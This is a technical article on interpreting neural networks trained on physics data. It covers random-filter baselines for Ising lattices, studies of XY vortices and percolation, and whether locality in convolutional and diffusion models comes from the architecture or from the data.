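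Training was still necessary, because an untrained network lacks the right output weights. The network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, which is the same form as a linear probe, so fitting a probe for $u$ supplies those weights. The high score means that random hidden layers would be good enough for the heat equation if they had the right output weights. In principle, training could solve the equation by changing only those weights.

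A more demanding measurement may separate networks that both score near 1. Researchers can give the probe fewer examples, compare code lengths, or choose targets with sharp features, as Patil and colleagues did for their new equations. These changes are less likely to help with the drug-design network, where both scores were near 0.58, well below the maximum. The probes may have had the wrong target there, because the network was trained to choose the next reaction and none of the eleven properties describes that choice.

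## Which quantities do locality and weight sharing supply without training?

A short calculation is enough to find which quantities random weights supply in a small convolutional layer on an Ising lattice, but for most networks the only way to find out is to run the untrained baseline.

### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, the filter, across the lattice. At each position, a 2 by 2 filter computes a weighted sum of four spins,

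$$a_{x,y} = \sum_{i,j\in\{0,1\}} w_{ij}\, s_{x+i,\,y+j},$$

and the layer applies a nonlinearity to the result. The sites that can affect a unit make up its receptive field, which here has four sites. This is what locality means. Weight sharing means that the four weights $w_{ij}$ are the same at every position. A fully connected layer that turned 4096 spins into 4096 outputs would have almost 17 million weights.

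Stacking layers enlarges the receptive field, so a unit in a second layer of 2 by 2 filters depends on 3 by 3 sites, and a unit in a third layer depends on 4 by 4 sites. Global average pooling then replaces all the outputs of a filter with their mean. On a lattice with wrapped edges, moving the whole configuration sideways moves the outputs by the same amount and leaves their mean unchanged.

### An exact calculation

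Take random 2 by 2 filters without a bias (an added constant), apply ReLU, and average over the lattice. Let $s_1, s_2$ be the top two spins in a window, $s_3, s_4$ the bottom two, and $x = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + w_3s_3 + w_4s_4$. The calculation starts from

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12\big(x + |x|\big).$$

The first term is easy to average because each spin is the top left corner of exactly one window, the top right of exactly one other, and so on. The mean of $x$ is therefore $(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4)\,m$.

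For the second term, note that any function of four spins is a sum of products of those spins with fixed coefficients. Since $|x|$ does not change when all four spins flip, products of one or three spins drop out, which leaves

$$|x| = c_0 + \sum_{k<l} c_{kl}\, s_k s_l + c_{1234}\, s_1s_2s_3s_4 .$$

Each coefficient is the average, over the 16 possible arrangements of the spins, of $|x|$ times the product in question. Averaged over the lattice, $s_1s_2$ and $s_3s_4$ both give the mean product of horizontal neighbours, $C_h$. In the same way, $s_1s_3$ and $s_2s_4$ give the vertical correlation $C_v$, the products $s_1s_4$ and $s_2s_3$ give two diagonal correlations $D_1$ and $D_2$, and the last product gives a four-spin correlation $Q$. The pooled feature is therefore

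$$f = \tfrac12\Big[c_0 + \big(\textstyle\sum_k w_k\big) m + (c_{12}+c_{34})\,C_h + (c_{13}+c_{24})\,C_v + c_{14}D_1 + c_{23}D_2 + c_{1234}\,Q\Big].$$

Whatever the weights, $f$ is a combination of the same seven numbers: a constant, $m$, $C_h$, $C_v$, $D_1$, $D_2$ and $Q$.

For example, let the top weights be 0.5 and 0.4 and the bottom weights −0.3 and 0.2. The coefficients come out as

$$|x| = 0.6 + 0.3\,s_1s_2 - 0.2\,s_1s_3 + 0.1\,s_1s_4 - 0.1\,s_2s_3 + 0.1\,s_2s_4 - 0.1\,s_3s_4 + 0.1\,s_1s_2s_3s_4,$$

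which gives

$$f = 0.3 + 0.4\,m + 0.1\,C_h - 0.05\,C_v + 0.05\,D_1 - 0.05\,D_2 + 0.05\,Q .$$

On a lattice with all spins up, all seven numbers are 1 and $f = 0.8$, the sum of the weights. With all spins down, $m=-1$ and $f=0$. On a checkerboard, $x$ alternates between 0.6 and −0.6, so the mean after ReLU should be 0.3, which matches the formula.

Another random filter gives another combination. If six filters have linearly independent combinations, a linear probe with a constant term can solve for all six unknowns. Some random sets may fail, for example because $Q$ drops out of any filter in which the absolute value of one weight exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other three. The chance of failure shrinks as filters are added, and a few dozen should be enough.

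The energy is $E = -N(C_h + C_v)$, so the probe recovers both the magnetization and the energy with an $R^2$ of 1, although nothing has been trained. This result is stronger than the general one for random features, which guarantees only an approximation at some unspecified width.

Only the untrained-network baseline shows that training contributed nothing. The layer does well on the other checks. On a symmetric sample, the input baseline for the energy is 0, so the layer beats it by the largest possible margin. Selectivity is also high. With equal numbers of plus and minus signs, the signed magnetization $m_\tau$ is uncorrelated with every pooled feature, so selectivity for $m$ is exactly 1. The corresponding control for the energy scores close to 0 at any single temperature.

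Some researchers build networks around this kind of expansion. *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that ReLU mixes correlations of all orders, which makes it hard to tell what a network measures, and replaces ReLU with operations that compute each order separately. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter from experimental quantum simulator* (2026) writes the output of each filter shape as a sum of spin correlations and fits the coefficients to see which correlations a trained network uses.

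### What the layer cannot supply

A linear probe cannot recover $|m|$ from the pooled features. Computing $|m|$ would require two more ReLU units after the pooling. On completely random spins, the probe would explain only about 0.2% of the variance of $|m|$.

A more basic limit prevents a probe from recovering any quantity that depends on larger distances. One configuration of the 64 by 64 lattice has four vertical stripes, alternately up and down, each 16 columns wide. A second has stripes 24, 16, 8 and 16 columns wide. Both contain the same number of windows of each kind, so all seven numbers are the same. But the largest cluster of up spins has 1024 sites in the first configuration and 1536 in the second, and the correlation between spins 16 columns apart is −1 in the first and −0.5 in the second. No 2 by 2 filter followed by averaging can distinguish the two, even after training, so no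 probe on its output can either.

| Quantity | Linear probe on averaged random 2 by 2 filters |
|---|---|
| Magnetization $m$ | exact |
| Energy | exact |
| Diagonal and four-spin correlations | exact |
| Absolute magnetization | partial; needs a further nonlinearity |
| Correlations between distant spins | only through their statistical link with the seven numbers |
| Size of the largest cluster | only through such a link |
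| Pairing of vortices (in the XY model, below) | only through such a link |

The last three rows are more informative targets, unless they correlate too strongly in the sample with quantities the architecture supplies without training. In a sweep over many temperatures, for example, the energy alone predicts much about the largest cluster. Deeper networks have larger receptive fields, so the list must be reworked for each architecture.

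### Magnetization or energy

Architecture also affects what a network finds when it is trained. In the founding experiment, Tanaka and Tomiya (2016, *Detection of phase transition via convolutional neural networks*) trained networks to estimate the temperature of Ising configurations. They found that the output weights changed abruptly near the critical temperature, which they had never given to the networks. In the convolutional networks that showed this change, the 3 by 3 filters had an average weight of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the 1/9 of a plain local average, so they suggested that the filters measured local magnetization. They had also applied a weak magnetic field that made nearly all cold lattices point down, which makes the signed magnetization a good guide to temperature.

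Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018), in *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, trained two kinds of network on the same temperature labels and looked at what their hidden units computed. They used 2000 configurations of a 16 by 16 lattice at each of 20 temperatures.

The fully connected network identified the right temperature 16.8% of the time. When Kashiwa and colleagues reduced its hidden layer to three units, one unit followed $m$, one followed $-m$, and one was nearly constant. The network can use the constant as a threshold, classifying the lattice as cold if $m$ or $-m$ exceeds it and as hot otherwise. This separates the two phases but cannot distinguish temperatures within a phase. Adding hidden units only produced copies of the same patterns.

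The convolutional network was right 35.9% of the time, and Kashiwa and colleagues put the best possible accuracy at 40.1%. They explain that the network's hidden units followed the energy because the energy changes with temperature over the whole range, whereas the magnetization hardly changes except near the critical point.

Morishita and Todo's later experiment on the ferromagnet replicated this contrast on a larger lattice. They used the convolutional layer from the calculation above but replaced the plain average with position-dependent readout weights. They report that, after training, all the readout weights for a given filter had the same sign. The network had therefore ended up with something close to a plain sum over the lattice.

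Did training have to produce the energy in these networks? For equally common temperatures, the probability that a configuration $s$ came from temperature $T$ satisfies

$$\ln P(T\mid s) = -\frac{E(s)}{T} - \ln Z(T) + \text{const},$$

where $Z(T)$ is the sum of $e^{-E/T}$ over all configurations and the last constant is the same for every $T$. For each temperature, the right-hand side is a linear function of the energy. An output layer trained on pooled features from random filters could therefore reach the best possible accuracy in both studies, without any change to the filters. Kashiwa and colleagues' own network is not covered by the exact calculation, since its filters do not overlap and its last convolutional layer has separate weights for different regions of the lattice. Still, without an untrained baseline, finding the energy in a convolutional network is weak evidence that training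 put it there.

The fully connected networks with three hidden units could not have computed the energy, because three weighted sums of spins do not determine it. So the comparison shows more about what each architecture can easily compute than about which quantity it would tend to learn if it could compute both.

### Suchsland and Wessel's diagnostics

Suchsland and Wessel (2018) showed in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks* that the training data also matter. They first generated 32 by 32 Ising lattices with an algorithm that flips whole clusters of spins, so cold lattices were always strongly magnetized. A fully connected network with four hidden units tracked the magnetization and classified 98% of configurations correctly as above or below $T_c$.

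They then switched to an algorithm that flips one spin at a time. Some cold lattices got stuck with two large domains of opposite sign, so their $|m|$ was small. The weights of a fully connected network with 16 hidden units developed crossed horizontal and vertical stripes that matched the usual shapes of these domains. Its activations no longer had a clear overall relation to $m$, and its accuracy was about 97%. A convolutional network with eight 2 by 2 filters reached 99%.

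Suchsland and Wessel sorted the filters of the convolutional network into two groups. Some had weights of one sign and averaged the spins, which they took as a measure of magnetization. Others subtracted neighbouring spins and so picked out domain walls, which measure the energy. The division is less clean than it looks, because of the ReLU. For a filter with four weights of 1/4, the formula above gives

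$$f = 0.1875 + 0.5\,m + 0.125\,(C_h + C_v) + 0.0625\,(D_1 + D_2 - Q),$$

so even a perfect averaging filter passes on the energy. Adding the output of the filter with all four signs reversed cancels $m$ altogether. Inspecting filters is therefore not enough to tell which quantity reaches the output.

Suchsland and Wessel's second diagnostic avoids this problem by looking at the network's errors. It builds on learning by confusion, a method in which a researcher guesses a transition temperature $T^*$, labels all configurations as above or below it, trains a network on these labels, and measures its accuracy. Repeating this for many guesses gives a curve of accuracy against $T^*$. Suchsland and Wessel computed the same curve for a trivial classifier that compares one physical quantity, such as the energy, with a threshold. If the network relies on that quantity, the two curves should agree.

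For the Ising model without the stuck domains, the convolutional network's curve closely followed the energy's over the whole temperature range. The magnetization's curve matched the network's equally well at low temperatures but less well above $T_c$. Agreement between curves is not proof, since two quantities can lead to similar errors. But the test uses no probe, so a probe can't account for any of the agreement.

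### Training on two configurations

In *Detecting the 3D Ising model phase transition with a ground-state-trained autoencoder*, Abuali, Clarke and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. The training set contained only two distinct configurations of the three-dimensional lattice, with 1000 copies of all-up and 1000 of all-down. They then applied the autoencoder to simulated configurations at 84 temperatures.

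The reconstruction error rose with temperature and was closely related to $|m|$. Abuali and colleagues used the temperature at which the error fluctuated most to estimate a critical temperature of 4.5128 ± 0.0058. The accepted value is 4.5115. They estimated the critical exponent $\nu$, which describes how the transition sharpens on larger lattices, as 0.63 ± 0.27, compared with the accepted value of 0.630.

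Two distinct training examples contain no information about how spins fluctuate, so the architecture probably did much of the work. Consider a fixed filter that replaces each spin with a weighted average of nearby spins, where the weights $g_r$ add up to 1. It reproduces both training lattices perfectly. On any other lattice, its mean squared error is

$$1 - 2\sum_r g_r\, C(r) + \sum_{r,r'} g_r g_{r'}\, C(r-r'),$$

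where $C(r)$ is the mean product of two spins separated by $r$. This is a sum of short-range correlations, much like the energy, and the energy of the Ising model fluctuates most near the critical temperature. A fixed local average would probably find the transition too. Abuali and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much their training added.

### Vortices in the XY model

The XY model is a harder test because its transition has no local signature of this kind. Each site has an arrow with an angle $\theta_i$ instead of an up or down spin, and the energy is $-\sum\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$ over neighbours. The changes in angle around a square of four neighbouring sites, each taken between −π and π, usually add up to 0, but they add up to 2π around a vortex and −2π around an antivortex. Vortices and antivortices stay bound in pairs below a temperature of about 0.893 and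 separate above it.

An infinite XY lattice has no magnetization at any temperature above zero, but a finite one does, and its magnetization shrinks very slowly as the lattice grows. At the transition, the magnetization of an $L$ by $L$ lattice is proportional to $L^{-1/8}$, so going from $L=16$ to $L=64$ reduces it by only 16%.

A 2 by 2 window is large enough to detect a vortex, but on a lattice with wrapped edges the average of the signed results is always zero, because each pair of neighbours belongs to two squares that count its angle difference with opposite signs. Averaging the absolute values gives the density of vortices. It doesn't show whether they are paired, because that depends on the distances between them, which no average over small windows measures.

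Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, trained a convolutional network with two layers of 3 by 3 filters to distinguish the two phases from the raw angles. The network was accurate, and more so on larger lattices, but the transition temperature it predicted did not shift with lattice size as theory requires. The predicted temperature did shift as required when the input was vortices computed beforehand.

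In a further test that used learning by confusion, the network reached over 98.5% accuracy on raw angles from 64 by 64 lattices for every guessed transition temperature below the true one. The magnetization would make this possible because it changes steadily with temperature, while the vortices in cold lattices look much alike. Beach and colleagues concluded that the network used the magnetization. The evidence is indirect, since they did not compare the network's activations with the magnetization.

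They then designed a network that could compute vortices exactly. Four 2 by 2 filters take the differences in angle around each square, a fixed function brings each difference into the range from −π to π, and a last filter adds them up. They trained it in three ways:

- With the vortex-computing weights held fixed, it did worse than the other two versions on lattices smaller than 16 by 16 and better on those larger than 32 by 32.
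- When it started from those weights but could change them, it kept computing vortices on lattices of 32 by 32 and above, and abandoned them on small ones.
- From random weights, it never found vortices on any lattice size.

So on large lattices, training did not reach the vortex solution even though it was available, stable and better. A network's failure to find a quantity does not show that its architecture excludes the quantity or that the quantity is useless for the task.

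Suchsland and Wessel reached a different conclusion about what a convolutional network uses in this model. Their network had one layer of twelve 2 by 2 filters. About half of these computed differences between neighbouring angles. Four others corrected for the jump from 2π to 0, which can give nearly parallel arrows very different angles. The combined input to a unit in the next layer was almost a linear function of the energy. The network's confusion curve had roughly the same shape as the energy's, though at low temperatures it also stayed close to the magnetization's. Suchsland and Wessel measured activations, which is more direct than Beach and colleagues' inference, but the networks differed in depth and filter size, so both groups may be right about their own network.

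Suchsland and Wessel found a link with vortices only when they supplied vortices as the input, although *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* describes their filters as a sign that the network tends to learn vortex structure. With vortices as input, the network tracked vortex density, which is easy to compute by averaging. Density is the wrong quantity for locating the transition because it rises fastest at a temperature of about 1.1, well above the transition temperature of 0.893. Supplying vortices is still common practice. *Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transitions* (2025) describes methods that take either raw spins or precomputed vortices and use a convolution to capture how vortices and antivortices are arranged.

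### Percolation and the largest cluster

In percolation, each site of a lattice is occupied at random with probability $p$, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. When $p$ is above a threshold, about 0.593 on a large square lattice, one cluster spans the lattice from side to side. The density of occupied sites is the average of the input, whereas whether a cluster spans the lattice depends on how all the sites connect.

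Bayo, Honecker and Römer (2023), in *The percolating cluster is invisible to image recognition with deep learning*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 17 convolutional layers, to recognise spanning clusters on 100 by 100 lattices. The network classified 92.6% of test lattices correctly, but the density alone predicts the right answer for most lattices. Based on their figures, a classifier that used only the density would make about 2,290 errors on the 31,000 test lattices, and the network made about 2,280.

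The errors also occurred on lattices whose density suggests the wrong answer. At four densities just below the threshold for this lattice size, 492 of 4000 lattices had a spanning cluster, and the network missed 485 of them. At four densities just above it, 864 lattices had no spanning cluster, and the network classified 746 of them as spanning. Among lattices of equal density near the threshold, its answers correlated with the correct ones at no more than about 0.12.

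Bayo and colleagues blame the local filters, but these cannot be the whole explanation, because stacking layers widens the receptive field. In the standard ResNet-18, a unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 435 sites wide, far wider than the lattice. A likelier reason is that density is very easy for such a network to compute and already gives the right label more than nine times out of ten, so learning the much harder task of tracing connections would improve accuracy little.

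The structure can also come from preprocessing. In *Siamese Neural Network for Label-Efficient Critical Phenomena Prediction in 3D Percolation Models*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a fully connected network to judge whether two lattices belong to the same phase, using examples with densities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Before training, a conventional algorithm erased everything except the largest cluster in each lattice. The first principal component of the network's 32 output features then correlated above 0.99 with the fraction of the lattice in the largest cluster, which is the order parameter of percolation on a finite lattice.

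Wang and colleagues call this autonomous discovery of the order parameter, but once the other clusters are removed, the order parameter is the average of the input, so a linear probe on the input would recover it perfectly. The correlation is also less impressive than it sounds, because it covers all densities from 0 to 1. If the largest cluster contains almost no sites below the threshold and all occupied sites above it, density alone has a correlation of about 0.98 with the cluster's size.

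Wang and colleagues also trained the network on the raw lattices. It placed the transition at a density of 0.22 instead of the correct 0.312, and they concluded that it had learned the density. They say that the network tends to compute averages of its input and that extracting the cluster turns this tendency into an advantage. The same tendency explains why the network, trained on a simple cubic lattice, also located the transition on a face-centred cubic one, at 0.200 ± 0.002 against an accepted 0.199. The algorithm that extracts the cluster takes account of which sites are neighbours, so the network only has to count the sites that remain.

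## How can built-in locality be told from locality learned from data?

A layer of 2 by 2 filters is local by design, but many networks that could use their whole input also end up relying on small neighbourhoods. Researchers usually measure this with the sensitivity field of an output, the size of its derivative with respect to each input. In a U-Net, a convolutional image network that also works on shrunken copies of the image, every output pixel can depend on the entire image, but after training its sensitivity field often covers only a few pixels. The convolutions may cause this by making nearby inputs easier to combine. Or distant pixels may matter little for the task, in which case a network of any design would learn to ignore them.

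### Rearranging the lattice

One way to separate these explanations is to pick a random permutation $\pi$ of the 4096 lattice sites and apply it to every configuration, so that $s'_i = s_{\pi(i)}$. Anyone who knows $\pi$ can undo it, so the data keep all their information. The magnetization does not change. The energy is still a sum of 8192 products, but on average only 8 of those pairs are still neighbours. (The random-gauge test changes the signs of the spins and leaves the neighbourhoods intact.)

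Researchers would then train fully connected, convolutional and locally connected networks on the original and the rearranged lattice. A locally connected network has small windows like a convolutional one, but separate weights for each window. Both of these should have enough layers for an output to depend on the whole lattice, since otherwise they could not become nonlocal. The two explanations predict that the sensitivity fields will cover the following sites after training, where "former neighbours" are spins that were neighbours before the permutation:

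| Network | Lattice | If the design causes locality | If the data cause locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | spread over the lattice | neighbours |
| Fully connected | rearranged | spread over the lattice | former neighbours |
| Locally connected | original | neighbours | neighbours |
| Locally connected | rearranged | neighbours on the new grid | former neighbours |
| Convolutional | original | neighbours | neighbours |
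| Convolutional | rearranged | neighbours on the new grid | former neighbours, as far as shared weights allow |

Training a convolutional network only on the original lattice therefore cannot show whether its locality is built in or learned from data. On the rearranged lattice, the result may be mixed because the directions to former neighbours vary from site to site, and one shared filter cannot cover them all.

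A fully connected network must be equally accurate on the original and rearranged lattices, apart from chance. This follows from a symmetry like the one in the random-gauge test, because swapping independent random starting weights leaves them statistically unchanged and the usual training methods treat all inputs alike. The other networks will do worse on the rearranged lattice if the task requires the energy. In the pooled random filters, for example, the correlation $C_h$ becomes the mean product of 4096 mostly distant pairs, which is close to $m^2$. A drop in accuracy shows that the built-in locality was helping, but not that it was the only possible source of local processing.

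*Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, a 2025 position paper, includes such a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, misclassified 1.4% to 2.5% of the test images, depending on how it was trained. When all images shared one pixel permutation, the error rose to between 4.1% and 6.0%. When each image had its own permutation, which preserves only the pixel values, the error was about 45%. The convolutional design clearly helped, but the network could still learn most of the task when a shared permutation scattered neighbouring pixels.

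### Local filters without a local design

Fully connected networks can develop local filters if the data have the right statistics. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, demonstrated this with artificial images. They drew a smooth Gaussian field $z$ in which the correlation between two pixels falls with their distance over a length $\xi$, and computed each pixel as

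$$x_i = \frac{\mathrm{erf}(g z_i/\sqrt2)}{Z(g)} ,$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. For a small gain $g$ the images are nearly Gaussian and look blurry. For a large gain most pixels are close to one of two values and the images have sharp edges, much like domains of up and down spins. The network had to tell images with $\xi = 2.8$ pixels from images with $\xi = 5.6$, on a grid of 28 by 28.

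To measure how local a unit's weights are, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2} .$$

If $n$ weights have equal size and the rest are zero, the ratio is $1/n$. It therefore ranges from 1/784 for weights spread evenly over the image to 1 for a single pixel.

A network with 100 hidden units reached over 98% accuracy. About half of the units developed a high ratio, with their weights concentrated in one small region, and the other half learned wave patterns across the whole image. In further experiments, the local units together covered the image and were shaped much like the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. By the symmetry argument above, if the pixels were rearranged, the same units would concentrate their weights on pixels that used to be neighbours.

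The control experiment used Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance. The network was only slightly less accurate on them, but none of its units became local. Ingrosso and Goldt explain the difference with a simplified network of one unit. Let $C_{ij}$ be the average product of two pixels and $T_{ijkl}$ the average product of four. For Gaussian images, the pairs determine $T$ completely, so

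$$\Delta T_{ijkl} = T_{ijkl} - C_{ij}C_{kl} - C_{ik}C_{jl} - C_{il}C_{jk}$$

is zero. For other images it measures the structure that pairs miss. During training, each class of images changes the weights by a term proportional to $Cw$ and a term proportional to $\sum_{jkl}\Delta T_{ijkl}w_jw_kw_l$. The covariance depends only on the distance between pixels, so its eigenvectors are waves, and the first term alone leads to a combination of a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the second term, the weights stayed spread out at every gain.

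Ising spins are also far from Gaussian, and the corresponding quantity for a single spin with mean zero is $1 - 3 = -2$. Ingrosso and Goldt cite work by Harsh and colleagues in which a generative network trained on a one-dimensional Ising chain developed local weights. But the fully connected classifiers of Kashiwa and colleagues and of Suchsland and Wessel learned uniform or striped weights on two-dimensional lattices, so non-Gaussian data alone do not guarantee local weights. The task and the amount of data also matter. Ingrosso and Goldt used either a new image at every training step or 100,000 images per pixel, and they note that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure in ordinary image classification.

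### How many examples built-in structure saves

Even if a network can learn locality, building it in may reduce the number of examples it needs. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated this reduction in a model with a known right answer. Each input has $P$ positions with $D$ Gaussian features at each position. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, produces the labels with a filter that spans $k_t$ positions. A second network, the student, trains on these labels, with a new example at every step.

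They first compared a convolutional student with a locally connected one whose filters had the same width. When the positions are uncorrelated, both follow exactly the same learning curve, but the convolutional student moves along it $P$ times faster. Each example corrects its single filter once from each of the $P$ positions, whereas each filter of the locally connected student receives only one correction.

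To study locality, Mori and Weber varied the width of the convolutional student's filter. A student with the teacher's width needs a number of examples proportional to $D$, and one with a wider filter needs a number proportional to $D\log D$. The wider filter has several equally good places to put the teacher's pattern. Random starting weights favour one side of the filter over the other only by an amount of order $D^{-1/2}$, and training gets stuck near a symmetric compromise until this difference has grown. If it grows as $e^{\kappa a}$ after $aD$ examples, it reaches order 1 when

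$$D^{-1/2}e^{\kappa a} \approx 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a \approx \frac{\ln D}{2\kappa} .$$

This result comes from solving the training equations numerically and is not a proof.

The wide student ends up with zero weights outside a window of the teacher's width, so it has learned locality. It must have learned this from the labels, because the inputs in these experiments were uncorrelated Gaussian numbers with no neighbourhood structure. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment the inputs were essential, since Gaussian images with equally informative labels produced no local units. "Learned from data" can therefore mean learned from the labels or from the inputs, and permuting the sites does not distinguish the two.

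Built-in locality can reduce the number of examples needed by much more than a logarithmic factor. Mori and Weber cite a result by Li and colleagues that fully connected networks need quadratically more examples than convolutional ones on some tasks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the usual steep growth in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger, if the function to be learned is local.

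Weight sharing can increase error when the positions are correlated and the labels are noisy, because errors in a shared filter then add up across positions. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two of six positions, Mori and Weber's formulas give the convolutional student about 3.2 times the final error of the locally connected one at the same small learning rate. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate separately for each student, the locally connected one was better after short training and the convolutional one after long training.

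### The dispute over image diffusion models

For image diffusion models, researchers disagree about where locality comes from. During training, such a model has to recover a clean image $x$ from the noisy version $y = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (pure noise). For a finite training set $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, the prediction with the smallest possible training error has an exact formula:

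$$\hat x(y) = \sum_i w_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y-\sqrt{\alpha}\,x^{(i)}\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

with weights that add up to 1. As the noise disappears, the nearest training image gets all the weight, so a model that followed this formula could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models generate new ones, which means that something keeps them from this optimum.

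Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that the architecture does. They derived the best prediction under two constraints that convolutions impose: each output pixel depends only on a window around it, and shifting the input shifts the output. The solution compares the window around each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training images. It then averages the central pixels of those patches, with weights of the same form as before. The generated image is a mosaic of training patches. Suppose the training set has only an all-black and an all-white image, much like the two configurations on which Abuali and colleagues trained their autoencoder. With 3 by 3 windows, the formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window.

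Kamb and Ganguli ran this formula and trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the images they produced. On each of four image sets, the median $r^2$ between the formula's images and those of the best-matching network was between 0.94 and 0.96. For a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image directly, the median was 0.77. The unconstrained formula's median for the same network was 0.48.

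The agreement is impressive for a formula without trained weights, but the formula does not predict the size of the window. Kamb and Ganguli measured it in the trained networks and found that it shrinks as the noise decreases. The architecture of their ResNet limits the window to at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 image. Their U-Net has no such limit, so convolution alone does not explain why its window is small.

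Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute the window to correlations between pixels. They start from the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter. For data with mean zero and covariance $C$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to the unscaled data, it is

$$W = C\,(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} .$$

Row $q$ of $W$ is the sensitivity field of output pixel $q$, and it depends only on the data and the noise.

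An infinite one-dimensional Ising chain shows how this produces locality. The average product of two spins at distance $r$ is $t^r$, and solving for $W$ gives weights proportional to $\mu^r$, where

$$\mu + \frac1\mu = \frac{1-t^2+\sigma^2(1+t^2)}{\sigma^2\, t} .$$

For $t = 0.8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\mu$ is exactly 0.5, so each weight is half the previous one. Raising the noise variance to 10 gives $\mu \approx 0.74$, and lowering it to 0.1 gives $\mu \approx 0.16$. The field shrinks as the noise decreases, as it does in trained networks, although this calculation involves no network.

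Covariance is enough here, though it produced only waves in Ingrosso and Goldt's control, because each output of a denoiser has its own target pixel, which singles out a location. The hidden units in a classifier have no such target.

To test their explanation, Lukoianov and colleagues trained a U-Net and a transformer (whose attention layers connect all parts of the image) on CIFAR-10, a varied set of small photographs. The two networks learned similar sensitivity fields, and both fields resembled the Wiener filter. On centred face portraits, the fields were not local and followed correlations such as those between the two eyes. The researchers also added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, its sensitivity field took the shape of the W. This is direct evidence that changing the data changes the field even when the architecture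 stays the same.

They also built their own formula, which takes the relevant pixels from the Wiener filter instead of a trained network. The comparison below includes a patch-based method that Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*. The numbers are the $R^2$ between each method's images and those of a trained U-Net without attention:

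| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained formula | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.303 | 0.795 | 0.283 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.523 | 0.733 | 0.301 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Same U-Net, trained from another random start | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

The Wiener filter outperforms Kamb and Ganguli's formula on all three sets. Kamb and Ganguli report much better agreement with their own networks, so the ranking may depend on which network a study tries to predict. The last row shows that two trained U-Nets agree almost perfectly on digits, while the best formula reaches only 0.491, so the networks share a great deal that neither explanation captures.

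### What would settle it

The two sides partly describe different networks. A ResNet limited to 17 by 17 pixel patches cannot use a correlation between pixels 20 columns apart, whatever data it is trained on. Kamb and Ganguli found that their U-Net produced better-structured faces than their ResNet, and that a formula in which each pixel knows its position described the U-Net better. They suggest this is because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every portrait. Their results thus partly reflect a pattern in the data that only the U-Net, the less constrained architecture, could use.

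For networks whose output can depend on the whole image, the evidence suggests that locality is learned from the data. Niedoba and colleagues compared four architectures, two of them transformers, and found that all departed from the unconstrained formula in similar ways. In the convolutional network they examined most closely, half of the sensitivity lay within 3 by 3 pixels at low noise and 13 by 13 at high noise. Locality shared by such different designs is more likely to come from the images or the training method than from convolution, although Niedoba and colleagues describe it as an inductive bias common to all the networks. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues say that the main role of an architecture is to capture the locality already in the data, though it also affects image quality.

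Work from 2026 has mostly extended Kamb and Ganguli's formula to networks that are local by construction. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tasks such as sharpening blurred images and filling in missing parts. The trained networks matched the formula to within a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for images with a few discrete pixel values. On CIFAR-10 images with eight values, the network and the formula agreed on the most likely value of a pixel 92% of the time with 3 by 3 windows and 82% with 7 by 7 windows. Larger windows have far more possible patches, so the training set covers a smaller share of them. These studies confirm the consequences of locality, but they cannot show where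 a U-Net's locality comes from, because they build locality into their networks.

*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that neither the data's statistics nor the denoiser's locality fully explains the generated images, and proves that tiny changes to an architecture can greatly change what a model generates. These findings are consistent with the W experiment, because two networks may have similar sensitivity fields and still generate different images.

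Comparing architectures is difficult because they differ in much more than locality. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls such comparisons "delicate" and studies only U-Nets for that reason. Training the same architecture on images whose pixels have been rearranged by a fixed permutation avoids this problem. If the U-Net's sensitivity fields then cover pixels that were neighbours before the permutation, the data determine the fields. If the fields instead stay compact on the new grid, where nearby pixels are no more strongly correlated than distant ones, their locality comes from the convolutions. A U-Net's shared weights would make a mixed result hard to interpret, so the test should include a locally connected version without weight sharing.

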